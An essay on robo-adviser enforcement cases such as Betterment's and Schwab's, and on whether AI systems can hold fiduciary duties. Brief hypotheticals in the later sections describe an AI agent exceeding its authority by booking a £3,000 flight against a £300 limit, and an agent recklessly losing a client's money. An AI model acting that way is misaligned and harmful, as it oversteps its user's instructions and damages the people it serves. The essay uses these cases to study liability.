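Betterment introduced tax-loss harvesting in 2014, and clients had switched it on in more than 275,000 accounts by January 2023. At first the software scanned each account for losses every trading day. In January 2016, because of limits on how much it could trade for clients overall, the firm split clients into two groups and began scanning each group's accounts on alternate days.

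Less frequent scans miss short dips. Suppose a client's $10,000 fund falls to $9,600 on Tuesday and recovers fully on Wednesday. A scan on Tuesday would find a $400 loss, worth $80 in tax at a 20% rate. Scans only on Monday and Wednesday would find no loss to harvest.

Betterment did not tell clients about the change or analyse what it would cost them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) quotes an article on the firm's website from January 2017, a year after the change, in which the firm still promised daily scans. Whenever the software harvested a loss, the client received an email saying that the service worked "automatically, every day". Some of these descriptions stayed up until the spring of 2019, when Betterment restored daily scanning. By then about 25,000 clients had lost roughly $1.9 million in potential tax benefits.

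The SEC objected that Betterment promised clients a daily scan for tax losses and did not provide it. It did not find that clients were entitled to a daily scan regardless of what they had been told. Scanning every other day was not necessarily careless, since a firm with limited trading capacity has to ration it, and few human advisers would look for tax losses even once a week.

Betterment limited tax-loss harvesting for clients who combined one of its portfolios with one from an outside manager, but it did not tell them about the limit. The limit was meant to prevent wash sales, which Wealthfront had falsely claimed to monitor for. If both portfolios could hold either of two similar funds, X and Y, but Betterment preferred X and the outside manager preferred Y, the software might sell X at a loss in one portfolio a week before a trade in the other bought X, creating a wash sale. Betterment's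 engineers therefore stopped the software from harvesting losses wherever the two portfolios overlapped in this way, though one disclosure suggested that harvesting would continue as normal. As a result, at least 3,200 accounts lost about $1 million in potential tax benefits between September 2017 and January 2019.

Betterment also made two coding errors. One kept two client databases from working together properly for certain accounts, and the other affected accounts in the name of joint trusts. In both cases, the software treated tax-loss harvesting as off when clients had turned it on. The errors affected about 760 accounts, at least 700 of which lost a total of about $1.1 million.

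The losses were spread unevenly. Dividing the SEC's totals by the number of accounts gives an average loss of about $76 for each client affected by the slower scan, about $310 for each account affected by the hidden limit, and nearly $1,600 for each account that lost money through the coding errors. But the coding errors caused only a little over a quarter of the $4 million that clients lost. The other $2.9 million came from software running as Betterment's staff had designed it.

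### How the errors lasted so long

The database error lasted nearly three years, and the trust-account error more than two and a half. Betterment learned of both from outsiders. A client asked about a trust account in June 2018. Betterment found the database error in January 2019, after an investment adviser who used its platform asked about the level of harvesting in the adviser's client accounts.

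These errors were hard for clients to notice. A missed tax saving does not appear on a statement, and a client who receives no email about a harvested loss may assume there was no loss to harvest. But the firm could have looked for the errors by having an employee compare the clients who had switched the service on with the accounts the software was scanning. That comparison required an accurate list of clients' choices, which Betterment did not keep between March 2016 and October 2017. When the SEC's staff later asked who had enabled the service during that period, the firm could not tell them.

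Betterment also handled the errors badly once it knew about them. It had established that the database error went back to 2016, but its emails to clients mentioned only missed opportunities in 2018. It credited some of them with about $28,600 for that year and paid nothing for earlier years. It wrongly concluded that nobody had lost anything from the trust-account error, and fixed it without telling the other affected clients. In July 2018, while parts of its website still described daily scans, the firm added a clause to its client contract disclaiming any guarantee about the frequency or timing of harvesting, and did not notify existing clients. The contract allowed Betterment to change its terms this way and left clients to check the website for changes. The SEC found that making material changes without notice violated the firm's fiduciary duty.

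In July 2017, five months after the SEC staff's guidance on robo-advisers, Betterment adopted an Algorithm Governance Policy that required the chief compliance officer or a deputy to consider whether software changes made existing disclosures out of date. The policy should have caught the false statements about scanning, but they continued for almost two more years. The SEC attributed this partly to poor communication between the engineers, who knew what the software did, and the compliance staff, who reviewed what clients read. In April 2021 Betterment began requiring both groups to take part in an annual review of its disclosures, and at about the same time it gave engineers more detailed guidance on when to consult the lawyers.

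PLANADVISER reported Betterment's reply that the problems involved less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested since 2014, and that it expected the median payment to an affected client to be below $100. These figures are compatible with the SEC's, since most of the affected clients had lost only a little through the slower scan. They also suggest that the software delivered nearly all the benefit it could find, although it found nothing for about 700 account holders.

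### Portfolios that served the firm's own group

Schwab's software handled clients' money as the firm had instructed. Schwab's own bank held the cash from clients' portfolios, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid to clients.

Suppose a client has $50,000 and the program holds 10% of it, $5,000, in cash. If the bank lends the $5,000 at 3% and pays the client 0.5%, it receives $150 a year, pays her $25 and keeps $125. That is 0.25% of her whole portfolio, the same as the fee a typical robo-adviser charged openly in the mid-2010s. Her own cost depends on what the money would have earned elsewhere in the portfolio. If the other investments return 5%, she gives up $250 and receives $25, so she is $225 worse off. In a year when markets fall, holding the cash reduces her losses.

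Schwab told its robo-adviser clients that their portfolios held cash, but the SEC objected to how it explained the amount. From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab attributed the amount in its disclosures to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". Yet the company's internal analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's director of enforcement, said the cash level "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

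The three subsidiaries paid about $52 million in disgorgement (giving up the gains from a violation) and interest, plus a $135 million penalty. The whole $187 million was for the clients they had harmed. The SEC found that all three had violated section 206(4), but it charged only Charles Schwab Investment Advisory and Schwab Wealth Investment Advisory under section 206(2). Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings. In a statement carried in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022), the company defended the product as giving investors the choice to let Schwab hold some of their money in cash instead of paying an advisory fee.

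Schwab kept that arrangement after the settlement. It says the cash allocation is still a required part of the service in 2026, and it now sets the interest rate each month to match the yield on one of its money market funds. The rate was 3.21% in June. A client who earns that rate gives up less than the client in the example, but she still has to hold some cash.

SoFi Wealth, a smaller robo-adviser, had settled a similar case a year earlier. On 12 April 2019 it sold other companies' exchange-traded funds from about 20,000 client accounts and bought two new ones that its parent company sponsored. It had not told clients that it preferred its parent's funds or that it hoped the purchases would help market the SoFi brand. It also intended to use clients' money to give the new funds substantial assets on their second day of trading, making them easier to trade and more attractive to the market.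 The SEC (2021) charged the firm with breaching its fiduciary duties and found that it had ignored the tax consequences that the sales had for many clients. A careful human adviser would have checked the tax bill before selling, so the case involved poor care as well as a conflict of interest. Someone at SoFi had decided on the switch, and automation let the firm make it in all the accounts at once.

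### What the examiners found in 2021

Enforcement cases cover only the few firms that the SEC charges, but its examiners also inspect firms that nobody has accused of anything. In November 2021 the SEC's Division of Examinations published a risk alert, a notice of common failings, based on its inspections of firms that provide electronic investment advice. Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021), a law firm's summary, reports that nearly all the examined firms received a deficiency letter, in which the staff list problems for the firm to correct. The summary gives no total for the firms examined, only that the staff reviewed discretionary programmes, which trade without asking the client each time, at "more than two dozen" advisers.

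Most of the firms had inadequate compliance programmes. Some had no written policies, and others had policies that did not cover the automated service, so nobody had to check whether the algorithms performed as intended or whether rebalancing happened as clients had been told. Firms that licensed their platform from another company often had no procedure for assessing that company's checks. Many firms did not test whether the platform's advice matched clients' objectives. Some relied on questionnaires that collected very little information, or did not ask later whether a client's circumstances had changed. Massachusetts regulators had made similar complaints in 2016.

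More than half the firms tried to limit their liability with contract terms that could conflict with their fiduciary duty. More than half also had problems with their advertising. Some did not make clear whether a client could speak to a human adviser. Nearly half of the firms registered with the SEC under the exemption for internet advisers did not qualify for it, some because they had no interactive website.

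The staff also reported that better firms tested their algorithms at least once a quarter, often with people from outside the development team. Most of these firms restricted who could change the code and told compliance staff about substantive changes in advance. Such notice would have given Betterment's compliance officer a chance to correct the website in January 2016. Firms with effective compliance programmes received no deficiencies for portfolio management, custody of assets or record-keeping. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the same examiners judged both the programmes and the results, and a firm that is careful about its paperwork may also hire better engineers.

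Dechert objected that some of these expectations required a degree of coordination between compliance, investment and software staff that was "not yet practicable". Betterment's experience counts against that, since it had introduced joint reviews by engineers and compliance staff seven months before the alert came out.

### Did the software fail, or did the firms?

InvestmentNews' *SEC warns of widespread issues with robo-advice* reported that many of the firms' algorithms "were failing to test" whether their advice suited clients, while Dechert's account attributed that failure to the advisers. The whole enforcement record can be read in the same two ways. It may show that software was unable to take reasonable care of clients, or that firms failed to supervise and honestly describe software that was adequate or easily corrected.

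Sorting the failures by type supports the second reading. Only Betterment's two coding errors were clearly cases of wrong code. Missing human checks contributed to the failures at Wealthfront, Hedgeable and Betterment, where nobody with the right knowledge compared what the firm published with what it did. All five cases involved misleading statements or omissions. At Schwab and SoFi Wealth, people in the firm had also built a conflict of interest into clients' portfolios. Some events fit more than one type. Betterment's slower scan, for instance, led to a false statement because of a missing check.

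The coding errors are the best evidence for the first reading. They show a failure typical of automation, in which a single mistake silently keeps denying the same service to hundreds of people. A human adviser with 600 trust accounts would also make mistakes, but would probably not forget the same task for all of them for two and a half years. Still, even careful engineers write faulty code, and an error does not by itself breach a duty of care. The lapse in care is much easier to see in the years when nobody at Betterment checked whether the service was running, which a program could also have done if someone had thought to write it.

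The second reading also calls for caution, because American investment law depends heavily on disclosure, and it is far easier to prove that a website was false than that a portfolio was unsuitable. The record would therefore show mostly misleading statements even if robo-advisers had often given poor advice. None of these settlements would have helped the woman who invested $10,000 while owing the same amount on a credit card, because the firm's statements to her could all have been true. Sidley's *SEC Identifies Deficiencies From Its Electronic Investment Advice Initiative* (2021), another law firm's summary of the risk alert, lists firms that did not test their advice against clients' objectives "or otherwise did not satisfy their duty of care". That is closer to the quality of the advice than any of the five settlements, but it concerns whether firms checked the advice, not how good it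 was.

The SEC cannot charge a program, so its orders would have named a company even if the software had been entirely to blame. The facts the SEC found are better evidence of fault than the names on the orders, and in most of these cases they point to a decision or an omission by the firm's staff.

### What answering involved

The sanctions differed widely between firms. Wealthfront's and Hedgeable's penalties went to the US Treasury and compensated nobody, though Wealthfront did send every client a copy of the order. Betterment paid $9 million into a fund for the clients it had harmed, more than twice the losses the SEC calculated. The Schwab subsidiaries gave up their gains and paid a penalty, and two of them had to hire an independent consultant to review their policies. Each proceeding named only companies, so no engineer, compliance officer or executive was a respondent.

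All the firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, except that they admitted its jurisdiction over them. No judge heard evidence about what the software had done or tested the SEC's estimates of client losses, and the findings bind nobody else. A firm may settle because a trial would cost more than the penalty. The findings are detailed and mostly based on the firms' own documents and systems, so they are good evidence of what happened, but they set no precedent on what a robo-adviser owes its clients.

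The record also contains only the breaches that somebody detected. A routine SEC examination led to the Betterment investigation, and the coding errors had come to light earlier only because two outsiders asked questions. Nobody knows how many similar errors went unnoticed. The cases also don't show how often robo-advisers fail compared with human advisers, who can conceal conflicts without any software. Newsfile's *SEC Charges Registered Investment Adviser Zoe Financial for Failure to Disclose Conflict* (2026) reported that the SEC settled with a New York adviser in September 2026 over an undisclosed conflict of interest.

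Most of the conduct in the five cases took place between 2012 and 2019, and all of it involved programs that applied rules their designers had written. Investigators could establish what Betterment's software did on a given day, work out what a daily scan would have found, and calculate the difference in dollars, because the same account and the same prices would always have produced the same trade. A language model's advice can vary from one attempt to the next, so it is much harder to establish what a client would have received if the firm had taken proper care.

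## Can something without intentions or assets hold a duty?

No AI system holds a duty of care or loyalty under current American or European Union law. American lawyers treat a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, and the EU never created the legal status for robots that its Parliament suggested in 2017. Two arguments support leaving the law as it is. The argument from mind is that a system that cannot act out of duty has no duties. The argument from remedy is that a system that owns nothing cannot remedy a failure. People often make both arguments together, but they support different conclusions.

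### The argument from mind

A thermostat keeps an old man's flat at 20°C through the winter. He depends on it, and on most days it heats the flat as a good carer would. But if he turns it down to 5°C by mistake in January, the flat goes cold, because the thermostat only responds to its setting. A carer would ask him what he was doing, because she keeps him warm out of a duty of care.

According to the argument from mind, to hold a duty one must be able to recognise it and act because one owes it. Nobody has shown that any present AI system can do that, so there are no good grounds for saying that one holds a duty. But a lack of evidence for a capacity does not prove its absence, so it does not support the stronger conclusion, which some people draw, that these systems certainly hold no duties.

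An AI agent is harder to classify than a thermostat because it can write about its duties. If a user asks why it recommended paying off a loan, it may answer that it has a duty to put the user's interests first. That answer is weak evidence that such a duty affected the recommendation, since a model trained on human writing could produce it either way.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, though they limit the claim to "the ones we currently have". Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. These results make it harder to deny that the systems pursue goals. But the argument from mind requires evidence that a system gives weight to an obligation because it is an obligation.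 Pursuing goals is not enough to show this, since a person can pursue a goal while disregarding their obligations, as a burglar does.

### Careful drivers and companies

Negligence law is a problem for this argument, because liability depends on conduct and mostly not on motive. A driver who slows down near a school only because he fears a fine has discharged his duty to the children. Fordham Law News' *In Fiduciaries We Trust*, an extract from an essay by the law professors Stephen Galoob and Ethan Leib, gives the starker example of someone who refrains from injuring another person merely because it would not be fun. That person has breached no duty in tort. If a good motive is unnecessary, it is not obvious why a duty-holder must be capable of one.

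The law can disregard why a person complied with a duty and still limit who is under it. American courts generally treat a child under five as incapable of negligence, even though she can scald her brother with a pan of boiling water just as an adult could. The driver near the school could have slowed down for the children's sake, and the duty gave him a reason to. The objection therefore weakens the argument from mind but does not defeat it. To hold a duty of care, one needs some ability to respond to it, but need not act from any particular motive on a given occasion.

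A language model may come closer to responding to a duty of care than older software did. A robo-adviser asks about credit card debt only if somebody has written the question. An AI agent told only to take reasonable care of a client's savings may ask about her debts even if nobody has mentioned them. Working out what a broad requirement means in a particular case is a large part of what people do when they have a duty of care. It is still unclear whether the agent is responding to the duty or reproducing what advisers usually ask.

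Companies pose a different difficulty because they owe duties but have no single mind. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a well-organised group can still form judgements of its own. Suppose three directors are deciding whether to offer clients a new fund. They agree that it must have reasonable fees, carry a suitable level of risk and be free of conflicts of interest.

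| | Reasonable fees? | Suitable risk? | Free of conflicts? | Offer the fund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the three conditions separately and follows the results, the company will offer a fund that every director would have rejected. So the company's judgement is not simply that of its members. List and Pettit conclude that such a group can be fit to bear responsibility if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand what is at stake and controls which option it takes.

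This shows that a duty-holder need not have a brain, but not that it can do without people who understand the duty. All three directors knew what a conflict of interest was and could have acted on that knowledge. As Lord Cranworth said in 1853, "A corporate body can only act by agents."

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan that traces legal personality over two thousand years. Roman corporate bodies, modern companies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and, recently, rivers have all had it. In every case, she argues, it worked through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this arrangement because they act without any legal status, and sometimes with no identifiable person in the responsible position. Supplying the missing officeholders would create something much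 like the companies that already use software.

Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* describes a proposal by Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, to use the flexibility of state laws on limited liability companies to create a company with no members and leave software in control of it. The company would have legal capacity, and the software would have it indirectly. But the company would hold any duty to a client, and the program would only run the company. Powell also points out that a state legislature could amend its law to prevent this.

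### A program is an instrument in agency law

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law that American courts often follow. Its *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which both parties must be persons and the agent must consent.

A "person" here is anyone or anything with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe duties, including companies and governments. According to Powell, a program cannot be an agent or have one under the commentary, which treats programs, animals and inanimate objects as instruments of whoever uses them.

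The commentary's notes cite an article by Joseph Sommer, who gave four reasons why a programmed machine cannot be an agent. It owes no duties, nobody can sue it, it has no will of its own and it has no interests. The first two follow from the law's refusal to recognise programs, so they cannot justify that refusal. The other two amount to the argument from mind.

Powell objects that the Institute was thinking of simple programs that follow fixed rules. Autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, can cope with events that nobody anticipated, and he thinks the law should recognise them as persons for the purposes of agency. He relies on the wording of the commentary, which calls programs instruments only "at present". But coping with the unexpected is a form of competence, which has never been enough to make something a person in this sense. A guide dog copes with unexpected traffic, yet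 it is still an instrument in this scheme, even though the notes to the commentary accept that animals have purposes and desires.

### Is loyalty harder for a machine than care?

In *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, Galoob and Leib (2018) argue that loyalty depends partly on how a fiduciary thinks. She must treat the client's interests as important in themselves, not just as a means to her fee, and serve the client for the right kind of reasons. Her commitment must also be robust, meaning that she would have adjusted her thinking if the client's interests had been different.

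An earlier paper, *Intentions, Compliance, and Fiduciary Obligations* (Galoob and Leib, 2014), contrasts loyalty with promising. A man who has promised to pay his sister £500 on Friday keeps the promise if a standing order he has forgotten about pays her. A person cannot be loyal by accident in this way. An adviser who recommends the best fund for his client only because it pays the highest commission this month has not been loyal, even though the client has the right fund.

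Galoob and Leib's main example of correct conduct with faulty thinking is a Delaware case involving a start-up, Nine Systems. In 2002 its board approved a refinancing that cut some shareholders' stake from 26% to 2%. The court decided that the price was fair, and even generous, since the company was worth almost nothing. It still found a breach of fiduciary duty, because the valuation was a back-of-the-envelope calculation and the controlling group held meetings on the Sabbath and Jewish holidays, when it knew the only independent director could not attend. Galoob and Leib treat this as a failure of deliberation. But the meeting dates can be proved from a calendar, so the case is better evidence that courts review procedures than that they examine anyone's thinking.

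Other lawyers think loyalty consists entirely of two prohibitions: fiduciaries must not make an unauthorised profit from their position, and must not let personal interest conflict with duty. English judges have applied these rules very strictly, most famously in the House of Lords' decision in *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942).

Regal owned a cinema in Hastings and in 1935 set up a subsidiary to lease two more. The landlord wanted either personal guarantees of the rent or £5,000 of capital in the subsidiary. Regal could afford only £2,000, so four of its directors bought 500 shares each at £1, the company's solicitor bought another 500, and the chairman, Gulliver, found outsiders to take the last 500. Three weeks later they all sold at a profit of £2 16s. 1d. a share, or about £1,402 on every 500 shares. Regal, by then under new management, sued for the profits.

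The Lords accepted that the directors had acted honestly and had meant to help the company, but the four who had bought shares still had to hand over their profits. Lord Russell explained that this liability "in no way depends on fraud, or absence of bona fides". The four were liable whether or not Regal had lost anything or could have bought the shares itself. Gulliver owed nothing because he had made no profit, and the solicitor kept his profit because the board had consented to his purchase.

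Galoob and Leib can accommodate this result. On their view, forbidden conduct is a breach even when the motive is good, but a fiduciary can also be disloyal without doing anything forbidden. They note that American lawyers face discipline for trying to break their professional duties, even if they fail. State of mind also affects how serious a breach is. In American bankruptcy, for instance, a fiduciary still owes a debt arising from his misconduct if he knew the conduct was improper or was grossly reckless about it.

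Not everyone accepts their account. Criddle and Fox-Decent, who apply fiduciary principles to government, dispute that fiduciaries have free-standing duties about how to deliberate. Another objection is that most professional fiduciaries work for money and so cannot have pure motives. Galoob and Leib (2020) reply in *Motives and Fiduciary Loyalty* that this objection misunderstands how motives matter.

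On Galoob and Leib's account of loyalty, a perfect record of good recommendations would not make a program loyal. One would also need to know what shaped its choices and what it would have done in other circumstances. Engineers could investigate some of this by varying the commission and the client one at a time. A loyal adviser's recommendation should change with the client but not with the commission. But a simple sorting rule that never receives commission data would pass this test, and few people would call it loyal.

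If loyalty only means obeying the two prohibitions, a program complies automatically. It receives no commission and, like Gulliver, keeps no profit, but the same is true of any inanimate object. Lord Herschell, in an earlier case that Galoob and Leib quote, justified the strict rule by "human nature being what it is", meaning the danger that personal interest will sway a fiduciary. A program with no interests of its own presents no such danger, so the prohibitions have nothing in it to restrain. They are useful against the company that designs or runs it, which does have interests. When SoFi Wealth's software bought its parent company's funds for 20,000 clients, the conflict of interest was SoFi's.

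Care differs from loyalty because much of it consists of observable work. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay from the American law firm ZwillGen, accepts that a machine can match a benchmark of competence but doubts that it fits naturally into a framework of loyalty. An AI agent can perform many of the tasks that care requires, but that does not make it the duty-holder on either view of loyalty.

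### Judging conduct without finding an intention

Much of the law makes liability depend on what somebody intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin worry that if a company replaces an employee with a program that has no intentions, the company might escape liability for things the employee could not have done lawfully.

They recommend two methods that lawyers already use for people and companies. One is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to apply an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the actual state of mind. Lawyers sometimes have good reasons to prefer a subjective test. For example, a newspaper that could be liable for every honest mistake about a politician might stop reporting on politicians. But a program has no freedom of speech to protect and liability does not discourage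 it, so that reason does not apply.

Ayres and Balkin describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and hold that the people and organisations that design and use them are always the responsible parties. They are therefore not proposing to give AI systems duties of their own. A court would assess the program's conduct, but a person or company would owe the duty. Similarly, a lift inspector assesses a brake against a standard that the building's owner has to meet.

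Their central principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. That principle is sound, but they add that a program doing a fiduciary's work should meet "the highest standard of care". This is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's finding that fiduciary care is often less demanding than care in ordinary negligence. The principle doesn't need the addition, because it only requires the standard that would have applied to a human in the same role.

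The principle that replacing a person with an AI system should not reduce the duty of care is also hard to apply, because the result depends on what a court compares the system to. Ayres and Balkin compare a language model that invents a criminal record for someone to a badly designed product, not to a careless journalist. Suppose an AI agent asks about debts in 9,999 conversations out of 10,000 but fails to ask one client, who loses £1,400. A human adviser who forgot to ask her would have been careless, but the agent's designers may have acted reasonably, because no affordable test would have caught so rare a failure. The client has a claim if the court compares the agent to an adviser, and perhaps none if it compares the agent to a product. Only the comparison to an adviser is consistent with the principle.

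Several later writers also use fiduciary standards without making the system a fiduciary. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) treats agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet when building software. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks) argues that a chatbot can create a fiduciary duty through what it tells a user about itself and the trust it encourages. But the duty falls on the deployer, much as a shop may have to honour a promise printed on its sign.

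### The argument from remedy

Suppose the man who inherited £40,000 lets an AI agent invest it, and the agent puts everything into a scheme that no competent adviser would have recommended. He loses £12,000. If only the system owed him a duty, he could at best win a judgment for £12,000 that he couldn't collect, because the system has no assets.

He would have the same problem with any other sanction. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, points out that human agents mostly comply with their duties because they care about their reputation, income, relationships and freedom. A model cannot lose a licence or fear prison, so liability cannot discipline it directly. Kolt likewise doubts that incentives and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, will work well on AI agents. Engineers can retrain a model after a failure, which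 may well improve its behaviour. But they work for the developer, so any legal pressure to retrain the model has to reach the developer.

Having no assets does not prevent someone from holding a duty. A human adviser who is bankrupt and uninsured still owes his clients care, and if he carelessly ruins one of them, he has breached that duty, even if suing him would be a waste of money. But the duty gives his clients little protection, particularly if nobody else owes them one.

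Firms might want to transfer their duties to a system with no assets, because they would keep the fees and leave clients with the losses. The argument from remedy is an argument against letting a system be the only duty-holder, and it would still be a good argument if the system had a mind.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, that tried to address robots' lack of assets. It made recommendations to the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation. *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the most controversial recommendation, which was to consider "a specific legal status for robots in the long run". The most sophisticated robots might become electronic persons responsible for making good the damage they caused. The Parliament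 also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

Insurance can solve the problem of payment. If the deployer has to insure its AI agent, the man who lost £12,000 can recover it from the insurer. The agent does not have to be a person for this to work, just as a car does not have to be one for its driver to be insured. The deterrent also stays with the deployer, which pays the higher premium if the insurer raises it after a bad year.

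Legal personality could even make clients worse off. Suppose a deployer registers its AI agent as an electronic person, gives it £100,000 and has no further liability. The agent then makes the same mistake for 50 clients, who lose £12,000 each. The agent has only £100,000 to cover £600,000 of losses, so each client recovers £2,000. If the deployer had owed the duty itself, they could have claimed against all its assets. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a larger reserve or by keeping the deployer liable as well, but in the second case clients would rely mostly on the deployer's liability for compensation.

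In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics wrote an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personality for robots. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do. They also objected that a status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, while one modelled on companies would assume there were people to represent and direct the robot. Rajagopalan's later history of officeholders makes a point similar to the second objection. She concludes that personality is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that enforcement matters more than status.

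The Commission never proposed electronic personality. In 2020 the Parliament changed course and recommended that new liability rules begin by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its obligations on the companies and people who develop, supply and use the systems.

Some American states have pre-emptively prohibited legal personality for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states and adds Tennessee to those that have enacted one.

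Refusing AI legal personality rules out duties as well as rights, though supporters of these laws often talk about rights. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* quotes the Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, as saying that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". The bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 expressly excludes duties too. It would prohibit an AI system from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). That would prevent both the electronic person and the company run by software.

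The Regulatory Review's article calls such laws premature and too categorical because they settle the question permanently while research continues. The objection is strongest against clauses declaring that AI cannot be conscious, a factual question that a vote cannot decide. It is weaker against clauses on liability, which a later legislature can repeal and which stop firms from shifting their duties onto software in the meantime.

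### The functionalist case

Functionalists judge a system by what it does, not by what it is made of or whether it has inner experience. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defended a "mind-less morality" of this kind in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules that govern those changes. They call such an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm.

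Judging an AI agent by its conduct has advantages. People already judge colleagues largely this way, since nobody can observe another person's intentions directly either. Judging by conduct also makes it possible to call an agent's treatment of a client bad without first settling whether the agent is conscious.

Floridi and Sanders distinguish being accountable from being responsible. They hold that an artificial agent can be accountable, in that it is the source of a harm and people may respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, but they do not claim that it deserves blame. Being accountable in this sense is also weaker than being answerable, because a program that engineers disconnect has neither explained its failure nor compensated anyone. Their account supports the view that a system can act well or badly towards a client, but leaves open whether it owes the client anything.

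In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White make a more practical case for treating some programs as legal agents, chiefly to settle when a program's actions bind its user. Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to book a flight for no more than £300, and it books one for £3,000. If the law treats the program as her instrument, like a pen, the booking looks like her own act. If the law treats it as her agent, a court can ask whether it exceeded its authority and whether the airline had reason to think the booking was authorised. An article in *Communications of the ACM* makes the same argument and stresses that the purpose is more to protect users and the people they deal with than to give programs rights.

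Chopra and White have identified a real problem, but solving it may not require a new kind of agent. American contract law already allows two programs to form a contract that no human has reviewed. A legislature could similarly limit the user's liability for unauthorised bookings without deciding what the program is. Gervais and Nay conclude that attributing an AI system's conduct to somebody achieves the practical aims of proposals for personhood. Agency law's rules on authority, which determine who is bound by the booking, can also apply to a program fairly easily. But its fiduciary rules require an agent that has agreed to be loyal, and it is much less clear what would count as agreement by a program.

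### What would change the verdict

Legislators could change the law to let AI systems own property, sue and be sued, and hold a reserve that the deployer could not withdraw. They might also impose duties on AI systems without granting them any rights. *Law-Following AI* (2025) is about designing AI agents to obey human laws, and a statute could place that requirement on the agent itself. But somebody would still have to build the agent that way and prove that it complied.

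The argument from mind would need new evidence about the systems. An agent that consistently protected a client's interests when the deployer's instructions, the available rewards and the chance of detection all changed would provide some. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could trace that behaviour to a representation of the obligation inside the model, and show that removing it changed what the agent did. This would not satisfy someone who thinks that duties require consciousness, but it would answer the narrower objection that the system's good conduct has nothing to do with having a duty.

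A duty would also need an identifiable holder. A human adviser who owes a client continuing care remains the same person throughout, but an AI model may conduct a million conversations at once under several deployers' names, and its developer may later replace it. The holder could be the model, the product built on it or the single conversation in which the advice was given, and a client who wanted to enforce the duty would need to know which.

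If a system did one day hold a duty of care, that would not automatically release the firm behind it, just as a nurse's duty to her patient does not release the hospital.

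## Who owes the duty when an AI system advises or acts for a user?

A firm that owes a client a duty of care still owes it after handing the work to an AI system. The handover changes how much the client must prove when the system gets something wrong. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant for advice, with no adviser or doctor involved, is in a weaker position, because the company behind the assistant may owe her only the ordinary care it owes any customer. Several writers argue that the company can owe her loyalty too, but they disagree about what creates that duty, which company owes it and when it begins.

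### Handing over the work without handing over the duty

Suppose a hospital trust buys an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. The trust owes its patients a careful diagnosis, and it can provide part of that care through the tool, as it does through a radiologist. If the trust had good reason to rely on the tool, tested it properly and kept checking its results, a correct reading discharges the trust's duty for that scan. If nobody tested the tool but it reads the scan correctly, the patient has nothing to sue over, though the trust was still careless and the tool may misread the next patient's scan.

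*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) is a statement on these questions published by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues guidance on how English law applies to new technology. It does not bind the courts, though they will probably take it seriously. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) summarises what a court would examine: which system the firm deployed and how it was tested, whether the firm took reasonable steps to choose it, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all.

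Professionals have further obligations. A solicitor has probably breached her duty if she uses AI to estimate a client's chances of winning and does not tell him. Telling him would not excuse careless work. But a solicitor who never suggests an AI tool for reviewing a huge set of documents may also be in breach, so a duty of care sometimes requires a person to let software do the work.

If the X-ray tool misses a tumour that a competent radiologist would have seen, the legal model that applies determines what the patient must prove against the trust.

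If the tool is an instrument, like a stethoscope, the trust is liable for its own carelessness in choosing, testing or using it. A patient who cannot show such carelessness loses her claim against the trust.

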